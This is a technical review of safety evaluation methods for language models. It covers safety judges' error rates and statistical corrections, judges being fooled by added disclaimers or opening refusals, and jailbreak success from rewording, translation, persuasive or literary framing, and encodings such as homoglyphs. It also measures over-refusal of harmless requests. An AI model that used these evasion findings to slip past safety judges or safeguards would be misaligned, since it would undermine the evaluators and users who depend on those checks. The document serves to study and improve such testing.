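The test contains no ordinary, harmless requests, so the false positive rates throughout the table cover only safe replies to risky questions and cannot predict how often a judge would interrupt normal conversation. The table also leaves out outputs that Yang and colleagues could not turn into a label, including 625 from NeMo Guard. A product using that filter would still have to decide whether to show the user the replies being judged. Some of the disagreements may be about policy, like the one over the smoking sentence, and a judge may not be able to adapt to a tester's policy. *Safety is Contextual,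 LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 judges were broadly unlikely to change their verdicts when the definition of safety differed from the one they already applied.

### Correcting a rate backwards

If a tester knows a judge's error rates, the formula can run in reverse. Epidemiologists have had this correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

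true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For WildGuard's reported 7.13%, this calculation gives (7.13 − 3.13) / (23.12 − 3.13), or 20%. It also gives 20% for YuFeng-XGuard's reported 22.65%. The reported rates differ by more than 15 points, but the corrected rates are expected to match because the calculation used each judge's exact error rates.

In practice a tester has to estimate those rates from a sample of replies with human labels, and the division magnifies any error. WildGuard's recall exceeds its false positive rate by only 20 points, so each point of error in the reported rate becomes five points in the corrected one. If its false positive rate on a new test were 5.13% instead of 3.13%, the same reported rate of 7.13% would correspond to a true rate of 11%, but a tester using the old figure would calculate 20%. The same two-point error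 with YuFeng-XGuard would change the answer from 20% to about 17%.

Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*² *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *p* is the reported rate over *n* replies, *t* is the corrected rate, *r* is the recall measured on *m*₁ unsafe replies, and *f* is the false positive rate measured on *m*₀ safe ones. Running the judge on more unlabelled replies shrinks only the first term. Suppose people label 100 unsafe and 100 safe replies, and the judge then scores a very large test set. At a true rate of 20%, the 95% interval still extends about 16 points either side for WildGuard and 11 for YuFeng-XGuard. A paper that reported 20% plus or minus 16 points would look less impressive than one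 that reported 7%, but it would describe what the tester knew more accurately.

The formula also helps decide which replies people should label. For WildGuard in this example, uncertainty about the false positive rate widens the interval more than uncertainty about recall does, because most of the replies are safe. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, perhaps ten replies of each type, and then choosing the rest in the proportion that narrows the interval most.

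Lee and colleagues' method depends on their assumption that the judge's recall is higher than its false positive rate, meaning that it flags unsafe replies more often than safe ones. PolyGuard fails this condition because it flagged 43% of the unsafe replies and 69% of the safe ones. If a developer halved the true rate of unsafe replies from 20% to 10%, the share of all replies that PolyGuard flagged would rise from 64% to 66%.

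With the exact figures, the correction would still return 20%, because a judge's errors can be corrected if their rates are known and stable. But PolyGuard's overall false positive rate depends heavily on how many role-play requests the test contains, and a different mixture could make the true and false positive rates equal or reverse their order. When they are equal, the correction divides by zero. PolyGuard's verdicts on this kind of material are therefore of no use for estimating a rate, and a tester needs a different judge.

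Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends it for judges that flag too much and warns that it cannot repair low recall. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harm a judge missed. In Yang's figures, WildGuard had the best precision of the seven judges, 65%, yet the correction lowers its reported rate from 7.1% to 4.6%, further from the true 20%.

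Even the full correction can make a comparison between two models less accurate if the judge's error rates are measured on one model's replies and reused for the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this reuse when a judge grades one model's replies more accurately than the other's. In simulations with a weak judge, the corrected comparison could be further from the truth than the raw one. In a real case, which used biology questions instead of harmful requests, the corrected results showed the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. One of the judges in that case was barely better than chance on one model (its recall exceeded its false positive rate by 9 points) and much better on the other (38 points). Fiedler advises measuring that difference for each model before trusting a shared correction, which reduces the number of labels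 saved by sharing.

### Text added around an unchanged reply

A judge's error rates can also change when the harmful content stays the same. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed passages before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from a public collection of jailbreak results, leaving the original text unchanged. Six kinds of passage, including disclaimers, ethical reflection, imitation reasoning and an opening refusal, were meant to make harmful replies seem safer, and three other kinds were meant to make refusals seem dangerous. Eight judges labelled the replies with and without the additions.

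Since models can give different answers to the same question, Zhou and colleagues also had each judge score most of the unaltered replies three times to find its noise floor, meaning how often its label changed when nothing else did. The DeepSeek judge's label changed on 4.8% of these replies, and no added passage changed more than 3.5% of its correct verdicts, so its results cannot separate an effect of the added passages from noise.

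Most judges' verdicts barely changed, with clear exceptions. An opening refusal flipped 19.9% of the correct "unsafe" verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, against a noise floor of 0.5%. Taking the majority of three verdicts only reduced this to 18.2%. The same refusal flipped 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was less sensitive to the refusal, but a preface claiming an educational setting flipped 12.3% of its correct verdicts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which was below its noise floor. A judge can therefore be almost unaffected by such framing, but not every guard model is.

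A shorter, stricter grading prompt, which asked only whether specific and usable harmful content was present, cut GPT-4o-mini's flips from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe. The new prompt made the opposite error slightly more common. Adding a passage of alarming commentary to a harmless refusal flipped 2.3% of correct verdicts, up from 0.4%.

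Two annotators checked a sample of 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. In the other ten, the supposed refusal contained usable harmful content, so the original label was wrong. The largest effects are hard to interpret because the passages that caused them combined several elements, which Zhou and colleagues did not test separately. An opening refusal also changes what a message claims, not only its style. Additions that changed only the tone flipped about 2% of verdicts on the two most sensitive judges. The chat models among the judges were small or mid-sized, and larger models might do better.

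The large effects were also concentrated in certain subjects. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 46% of the harmful replies about disinformation when they opened with a refusal, but on none of the 17 about malware. Harmful prose blends in with a polite opening sentence more easily than harmful code does.

Added text can mislead people as well as automated judges. Gao had two annotators label 80 harmful replies whose added text had fooled a judge. The annotators disagreed on five, and in two of those, one annotator had been misled by a refusal at the start of the reply.

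### The grading prompt and the style of the reply

A stricter prompt may not be enough to make a judge reliable, because small changes in wording can also change its results. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each one to grade six models' replies to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. Small changes of wording between prompts of the same design made more difference than larger design choices, such as whether to grade each claim separately or the reply as a whole.

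Some of this disagreement between prompts is less worrying because it was concentrated in copyright requests, where results moved by as much as 39.6 points. No other category moved by more than 5.4. The prompts shared a definition of harm that asked about specific and actionable information, which was a poor fit for the policy question of whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. DeepSeek V3 also remained the least safe of the six models and MiniMax M2 the safest under nearly every prompt, though models in the middle changed places. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can measure how much the prompts disagree but cannot identify the best one. Zhou and colleagues could call their stricter prompt an improvement because they knew that the replies had not changed.

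A reply can also keep its harmful content while every sentence changes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 labelled replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news and stories. Human annotators who saw only the rewritten versions gave almost exactly the original labels. The automatic judges performed well on bullet points and worse on stories. The share of harmful replies missed by the HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model trained to judge replies to a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 12% to 36%. The share missed by ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful replies than before but flagged more safe ones.

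Each of the 50 harmful replies counts for two percentage points, so the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more stories than originals. The sample is small, but the increase matters for the transformations in this report because nobody had designed the stories to fool a judge. A narrative voice was enough to cause more misses, and a joke usually departs further from the plain style of most labelled examples, although detecting harmful jokes also involves other problems. Deliberate additions caused even more misses. When Eiras and colleagues placed harmless text before and after the replies, WildGuard, which had been the best judge on the originals, missed every harmful one.

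These audits make it hard to give a judge a single recall figure. WildGuard caught 98% of the harmful replies in the original English sample used by Eiras and colleagues and 23% of those in the transformed Chinese test. The two tests differ in language, policy and transformation, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these. The HarmBench classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies in Gao's audit, which used 596 replies collected to validate that same classifier. Three small chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies in the same set, though Gao had not tuned their grading prompt. A tester using that audit to pick a judge would sensibly choose the classifier, but might then assume 97% recall on material where the true figure is much lower.

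### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

The most critical audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), found that four automated judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, averaged below 60% accuracy on a balanced set of replies, where guessing would have scored 50%. The set was drawn from 6,642 human-labelled replies by four openly available models to 100 harmful requests, some sent plainly and some altered by jailbreaking methods. Labellers scored each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked.

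The title claims more than the design can support, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This avoided paying people to read a great many obvious refusals, but it also excluded replies on which most judges would have scored well. The audit therefore measures how well judges classify contested replies that one judge has already flagged, rightly or wrongly, and cannot measure how much harm that first judge missed.

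In this sample, about 78% of the replies that the first judge flagged as harmful were in fact harmless. The paper gives the split as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but its counts (1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless) and the distribution of scores it describes show the reverse.

False positives inflate success rates most when a tester allows many attempts and counts any flagged reply as a success. Suppose every reply is safe and the judge wrongly flags 3.13% of them, the lowest false positive rate in the Chinese audit. If its errors are independent, 50 attempts at one request will produce at least one false flag about 80% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues found this pattern in a method that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, the method had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each rate by precision. This correction ignores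 harmful replies the judge missed, so the corrected rates are unreliable as absolute figures, but the method's lead clearly came from the judge's errors. They advise collecting several flagged replies for each request before concluding that the model has failed.

Using a panel of judges helps less than one would hope. Averaging the four judges' scores did not make them clearly match the human ratings, and on some requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. The Chinese reference labels could have the same problem, since Yang and colleagues accepted unanimous verdicts from three models and had people inspect only a fifth of them. Those three models are much stronger than the judges that Schwinn and colleagues tested and may share fewer mistakes, but their agreement alone cannot show that they do.

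Schwinn and colleagues also looked for requests on which judges are more accurate. Keeping only the 41 most reliably judged of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. A benchmark built from these would give steadier comparisons between models but would test a narrower range of harm. They point out that subtle propaganda may be much harder to recognise than explicit violence, so a test limited to easily judged requests could leave out replies whose harm depends on what they imply.

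## Experiments with reworded and translated requests

Even a perfect judge of harmful replies cannot determine why a model gave them. If a model answers 5% of the requests in an English test and 15% of those in a Chinese one, the language might be responsible, or the Chinese test might contain milder requests. Researchers separate these explanations with a paired design. They write each request in several forms that ask for the same thing, send every form to the same model, and compare the replies to the different forms of each request. Topic and severity are the same across these forms, so they cannot explain a difference in the replies.

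A change in the label can be attributed to the request's form if the rewriting kept the meaning, the judge reads every form equally well, and sending the original text again would have produced the same label. Experiments differ considerably in how many of these conditions they check.

Pairing also shows changes that an average can miss. If translation changes 20 responses from safe to unsafe and 20 others from unsafe to safe, the unsafe-response rate stays the same even though 40 labels changed. McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for such data, uses only the requests whose label changed and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than chance would explain.

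### Five forms of 370 requests

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled experiment of this kind. The experiment used 370 harmful requests from two public collections, covering physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing, and added four other forms of each: a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language and back; a Chinese translation; an English sentence with some phrases in Chinese; and an indirect or hypothetical question.

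A language model wrote the indirect questions, and translation software and fixed rules produced the rest. Chat models often distort harmful requests or refuse to rewrite them, which would have biased the set. Every model received the same text. Some earlier studies had the model under test do the rewriting, so their results mixed its skill at rewriting with its tendency to answer.

The five models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each ran at temperature zero, which minimises randomness, and could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no models in the test, judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it contained operationally useful harmful content.

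To check the judge, one person labelled 185 replies without seeing its verdicts. Zhou, Yao and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa for unsafe content was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in the mixed form. They describe the judge as stable across languages, which is fair, though the Chinese and mixed samples had only 55 replies each and one person did all the labelling.

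Across the five models, 12.4% of replies to the plain requests were unsafe, and the average for the other forms ranged from 7.9% to 12.5%. Of 20 comparisons between a rewritten form and the plain one, six were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and in five of those the model gave fewer unsafe replies to the rewritten requests. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where replies to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and replies to two changed from unsafe to safe, raising the unsafe rate from 7.6% to 13.5%. Smaller effects could have gone undetected, because in a typical comparison the label changed for only 26 requests.

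### Flat averages and a growing union

Different requests can fail in different forms. In this invented example with ten requests, a dot marks an unsafe reply.

| Form | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ● | ● | | | | | | | | | 20% |
| Paraphrase | ● | | ● | | | | | | | | 20% |
| Chinese | ● | | | ● | | | | | | | 20% |
| Indirect | | | | | ● | | | | | | 10% |
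| Any form | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | 50% |

The highest rate of unsafe replies for any single form is 20%, but the last row shows that half the requests draw an unsafe reply in at least one form. Indirect questions appear to reduce unsafe replies on average, although request 5 draws one only when it is phrased as an indirect question.

The real results show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The first four columns of figures below are percentages of the 370 harmful requests, and the last column comes from a separate test on harmless requests.

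| Model | Plain form | Worst single form | Any of five forms | Newly unsafe | Newly refused (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

The share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form (the union) is 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the unsafe rate for the worst single form. "Newly unsafe" requests, which were safe in plain form but unsafe in some other, make up 5% to 13% of all 370 requests and 6% to 15% of those that were safe in plain form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, indirect questions halved the unsafe rate to 7.3%, but the model still gave unsafe replies to 17 requests that it had handled safely in plain English.

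The number of requests that turn unsafe in at least one form can only grow as forms are added, just as repeating one request turns up more failures, so a high number alone is weak evidence. Zhou, Yao and colleagues therefore sent each plain request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's wording changed in 98% of the repeats, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe on either model. Chance variation in the replies is thus a poor explanation for the 9.2% of requests that became unsafe in other forms on GPT-4o-mini and the 6.2% that did on DeepSeek-V3.

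The case is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap but no measured noise floor. The repeats also used only the plain English text, and a model may answer less consistently in another language.

The failures under different forms overlapped considerably. The unions ranged from 12% to 28%, but would have reached 26% to 58% if the failures under each form had been unrelated. On average, a single form exposed 53% of the failures in a model's union, and three forms exposed 85%. A sixth form could enlarge the union, so three forms may expose less than 85% of a model's weaknesses.

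Some of the overlap may arise because three of the four rewritten forms use the same translation software. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the machine-made rewrites as preserving the original intent, but only 82% of the indirect questions, so the indirect questions seemed safer partly because some made milder requests. Excluding the rewrites that had lost their intent reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's union only from 27.8% to 25.9%. However, the same judge scored both intent and harm, so a misunderstanding could affect both scores.

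The 256-token limit may also have affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused requests in Chinese less often than in English (59% against 71%), but it also gave fewer unsafe replies. About a third of its Chinese replies were neither refusals nor unsafe, up from about a seventh in plain English. Some of these may have been answers that were cut off before they reached anything usable.

### Harmless requests change too

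Zhou, Yao and colleagues put the 250 safe XSTest questions through the same rewriting. Models answered between 6% and 18% of them in plain form but refused them in some other form. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, these new refusals were more common than new unsafe replies. Rewording seems to change decisions in both directions for requests near the boundary of what a model will answer, rather than only weakening safeguards.

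The comparison is rough because the harmless questions cover different topics from the harmful requests. Ordinary questions look less dangerous than those in XSTest, so they would probably produce fewer new refusals. These data can't show whether the harm gap (the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests) narrowed, but a tester with matched pairs could calculate it for each form and check.

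The models were also old by the time the paper appeared in August 2026. The figures are more useful for showing how a test that uses only one form of each request can mislead than for estimating how often current models fail.

### Rewrites that change much more

Other experiments found far larger effects. The main older example is SORRY-Bench, which rewrites each request in 20 ways. Xie and colleagues chose ten requests from each of 44 topics so that no topic would dominate, and tested the rewritten versions on eight models from 2023 and 2024. Technical vocabulary raised the share of requests fulfilled by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. Turning commands into questions slightly lowered the share for six of the models. Persuasive framings had the largest effect. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the plain requests and between 82% and 95% of the persuasive ones.

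Translation affected different models in opposite ways. The share of requests that Llama 3 8B fulfilled rose by 27 to 38 points in Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi, while the share for an early Mistral model fell by 28 to 58 points. Xie and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to its poor command of those languages. GPT-4o changed by no more than four points in any of the five languages tested. This test counts nonsense replies as refusals, so a model that fails to understand a request can score as safer. This also explains most of the cipher results.

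These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Stanford's AIMS lab, which catalogues AI tests, marks SORRY-Bench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates models well. In the lab's sample of 7,200 labelled replies, eight of 31 models had the same result on every item they answered, so those eight can't be ranked against each other.

A model with a low attack success rate on plain requests may still have a high one on disguised requests. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to recast requests from an industry safety test as exercises in literary, philosophical or theological interpretation. Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original requests and 55.75% for the rewritten ones (the paper elsewhere gives 55.14%). Success rates for the rewritten requests ranged from 37% to 65% across the five styles,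 and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash across the models. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), Golchin and Wetter removed openly alarming language from two standard sets of requests. The mean success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% on one set and from 10.55% to 79.10% on the other.

### Why the effects differ so much

The kind of rewriting probably explains most of the difference. SORRY-Bench kept the model, the judge and the underlying requests the same, and GPT-4o's score changed by at most four points when the language changed and by at least 52 when the request was reworded to be persuasive. Zhou, Yao and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o's unsafe rates in English and Chinese differed by less than a point. Translating an openly harmful request does not hide the harm from a model that can read the language.

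The humanities rewrites conceal the request's aim and give the model another task to complete, so they exploit competing objectives as well as unfamiliar form. Galisai and colleagues built on two jailbreaking methods that had already worked, so they had reason to expect these styles to succeed. Their results are evidence about deliberate disguise and aren't a sound basis for predicting what happens when an ordinary user rephrases a question.

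The judges may have inflated the figures. Three models voted on each reply without seeing the original request, and they were told to label a reply unsafe whenever they were uncertain. This makes them more likely to count a reply as a success when a model plays along with a literary exercise but writes something vague. All three judges were also among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, had written the rewrites. The judges did not flag everything, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9%. But a model with a low score probably refused most requests, and refusals are easy to judge, so its score is weak evidence of how often the judges wrongly flag replies that engage with the exercise.

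The rewrites may also have changed the meaning of the original requests. Galisai and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to preserve the harmful goal but don't report how often it did. Golchin and Wetter told their judge to rate a reply as safer if the rewrite had lost the original intent. This is a useful safeguard, but GPT-5.1 was both the rewriter and the judge. They also used a stricter criterion for replies to rewrites, which had to be both unsafe and practical to count, than for replies to the original requests, which only had to be unsafe.

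Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because the humanities test used newer models than Zhou, Yao and colleagues did, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and these newer models were safer on plain requests. An increase of about 50 points is too large to dismiss as false positives from the judge, but its true size is unknown without a measured false positive rate.

### Safety across languages

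Translation has a reputation as a way around safeguards, mostly because of one early result. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that translating unsafe English requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, raised the success rate on a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. That figure counted a request as a success if any of several languages worked, and the most effective single language, Zulu, reached 53%. Zhou, Yao and colleagues attribute their much smaller effects partly to better safety training since then and partly to checking that the translations kept their meaning.

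The largest recent study suggests that models are not always safest in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 315 harmful requests in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The researchers sent each version ten times to each of 61 configurations of models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and collected about 1.9 million replies.

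To separate the possible causes of a failure, they borrowed item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability and a question's difficulty together. Their formula for the probability of a safe reply is

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The request's difficulty in English is β. The language adds γ to the difficulty of every request and τ to the difficulty of this particular one. The multiplier α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

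If α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 0, the model replies safely 88% of the time in English. If another language adds 0.5 to every request and a further 0.5 to this one, with δ still zero, the rate falls to 73%. A plain success rate would show the 15-point drop but not how much of it was specific to that request.

English had the highest rate of unsafe replies in 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Many configurations are the same model at different sampling settings, so 22 overstates the number of independent cases. Which configurations showed this pattern also depended on the requests. On a second dataset, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. Eight of these were GPT configurations that had not shown the pattern on the first dataset, while eight Grok configurations no longer showed it.

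The size of the reversal also varied. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave unsafe replies 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was about 3%, so its reversal matters less in practice. GPT models more often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older account.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok might look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the requests. They found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies, too few to explain the reversal. Translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ, though native speakers traced some extreme values to serious mistranslations. Requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons were the most likely to become harder in particular languages.

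Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, where more requests got a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. A noise floor measured in English may therefore be too low for Swahili, and a tester who sends each translation only once could mistake this inconsistency for an effect of translation.

An experiment with Korean translations shows that whether translation raises or lowers harm can depend on the rest of the request. For *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) had professional translators put national security and public safety requests into Korean. Many of the requests already contained jailbreaking tactics. The study scored replies for harm by weighting each dangerous element by severity. Scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and on requests without local references they were lower for 12 of 14 models. Replacing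 American institutions and places with Korean ones in the English requests lowered the score for all 14.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues then removed the tactics from the requests, leaving one or two direct sentences. The average gap in compliance between the languages shrank to about one point. Five closed models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, while five openly available models complied 6 points more often. The tactics had probably lost some of their effect in translation because people had refined them in English on American models. Refusals of matched harmless requests also rose in Korean, about doubling in some cases, so not all of the added caution was useful.

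Recent models usually show modest differences in safety between widely used languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. On a safety scale from 0 to 1, it reported changes of between −0.12 and +0.03 from the English score to the average across all four languages. Including English in that average makes the differences look smaller. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reported fall from 0.65 to 0.53 implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 in all four languages only because filters blocked every request before it reached the model, so their scores don't measure how the models themselves handle translated requests.

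The gaps are wider in some African languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B were each 15 points more vulnerable in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Aya 101 appeared 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba requests, so its low rate is little evidence that a later version that had learned the language would be safe.

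### How well judges read other languages

Some of these differences could come from the judge. Zhang, Patel and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, compared it with two human evaluators on 300 replies, and found 93% to 97% agreement on whether a reply was safe. Native speakers assessed the Chinese, Thai and Bengali replies, but the people checking replies in the other non-English languages, including Swahili and Javanese, relied on Google Translate. Both the judge and the people checking it could miss an error that machine translation introduced or concealed.

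In the Korean experiment, 13 of 14 candidate judges agreed less with human labels on translated Korean than on the original English. Claude Opus 4.5's agreement (kappa) fell from 0.80 to 0.65. A less accurate judge could make harm appear to differ between languages when it doesn't, so Lee, Maurya and colleagues repeated the comparison with human labels on 97 tasks. All five models in that sample still scored as less harmful in Korean, though the difference was statistically significant for only two.

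In a joint test run by AI safety institutes and other government bodies from several countries, people checked replies in all ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the automatic judge disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and no more than 5% in Kiswahili. The amount of training text in a language is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can be trusted in it. The judge and the human labels disagreed most often when a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

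Human annotators usually rated the two models tested, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, as slightly less safe in other languages than in English, and every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. Privacy was an exception, with English among the less safe languages. But most languages had few annotators, and annotators sometimes labeled the same item differently when they saw it again.

Judges of replies in low-resource languages have been checked less. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests and 35 unsafe replies to 375 translated ones. A small guard model labeled every reply. The highest rate, 24% on one group of Yoruba requests, comes from six replies labeled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker has read. Using a different judge can change such results considerably. *AfriGuard* (2026) measured refusals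 in ten African languages with two evaluators. The standard evaluator found few refusals of unsafe requests in most of the languages. The evaluator developed for the project found more, possibly because it could process long inputs without cutting them off.

Many studies don't give readers enough information to spot this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes studies that report one agreement figure for all languages combined, or rely on a figure from an earlier English test. If a judge was 95% accurate in English and 65% accurate in Yoruba, readers would see only the average of 80%, which looks respectable.

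A fluent judge can still apply the wrong standard if a translated request means something different where its readers live. Canadian evaluators in the joint test assessed Cantonese replies for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request was meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright, but it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The request was therefore not harmful there, even though the translation was accurate.

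## Experiments with encoded requests and harmless controls

Soon after Wei and colleagues tested Base64 in 2023, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) introduced CipherChat, a method that showed GPT-4 could converse in cipher and often gave unsafe replies when it did. In most later tests, a tester likewise encodes a set of harmful requests, sends them to a model, and reports how often it refused or complied.

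A model may refuse many requests in such a test because of their format rather than their harm, as when Claude v1.3 refused a harmless role-play request along with the harmful ones. It may also be unable to read the text and give a reply that the judge counts as a refusal. These invented figures are for three models that each receive 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the same encoding.

| What the model does | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Can decode the text if asked |
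|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the harm | 95 | 5 | Yes |
| Refuses anything encoded | 95 | 95 | Yes |
| Cannot read the text | 95 | 95 | No |

Every model here scores 95% on a test that sends only harmful requests. Harmless requests show which model recognises harm, and a decoding test shows which one cannot read the encoding. The distinction matters because later versions may behave differently. A successor to the model that cannot read the encoding may be able to. A model that refuses requests because they are encoded turns away legitimate users, and if its developer trains it to stop, the 95% score does not show whether it would then answer harmful requests too.

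### Adding harmless requests

XSTest, the test for over-refusal, applied this kind of control to plain language. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions for each of ten types, including ambiguous words used innocently, violence inside video games, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They changed as few words as possible to make the unsafe contrasts. For example, a question about killing a Python process (a running program) became one about killing a person.

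XSTest also showed how much a model's system prompt affects these results. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full refusals of the safe questions from 38% to 14%. Adding safety instructions to a Mistral model's system prompt raised its full refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%. GPT-4 refused 6.4% of the safe questions, mostly those about fictional characters' private details.

All the XSTest questions are in plain English, so they can show whether alarming words cause refusals but not whether an unusual format does. Tests of encoded requests used unusual formats, but few measured how often models refused harmless requests in those formats. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reviewed eleven papers on attacks that transform requests and found only one that did. In 2023, Wei and colleagues included a single harmless control request, but they used it mainly to check whether a model could still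 answer correctly.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* adds the missing measurement, the refusal rate on matched harmless requests. It subtracts this rate from the refusal rate on harmful requests to get the harm gap.

A gap of 100 points means that the model refused every harmful request and no harmless one, while a gap of zero means that it refused both kinds equally often. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public collection that matches 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Because the themes match, a model can't get a large gap merely by avoiding certain subjects.

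### Four models and one encoding

The experiment used four openly available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small by current standards. The main encoding was homoglyph substitution, which replaces some Latin letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet, so the text looks like ordinary English to a person but the model receives different characters. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

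| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 82 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 81 | 91 | 30 | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 79 | 93 | 48 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 37 | 91 | 63 | 28 |

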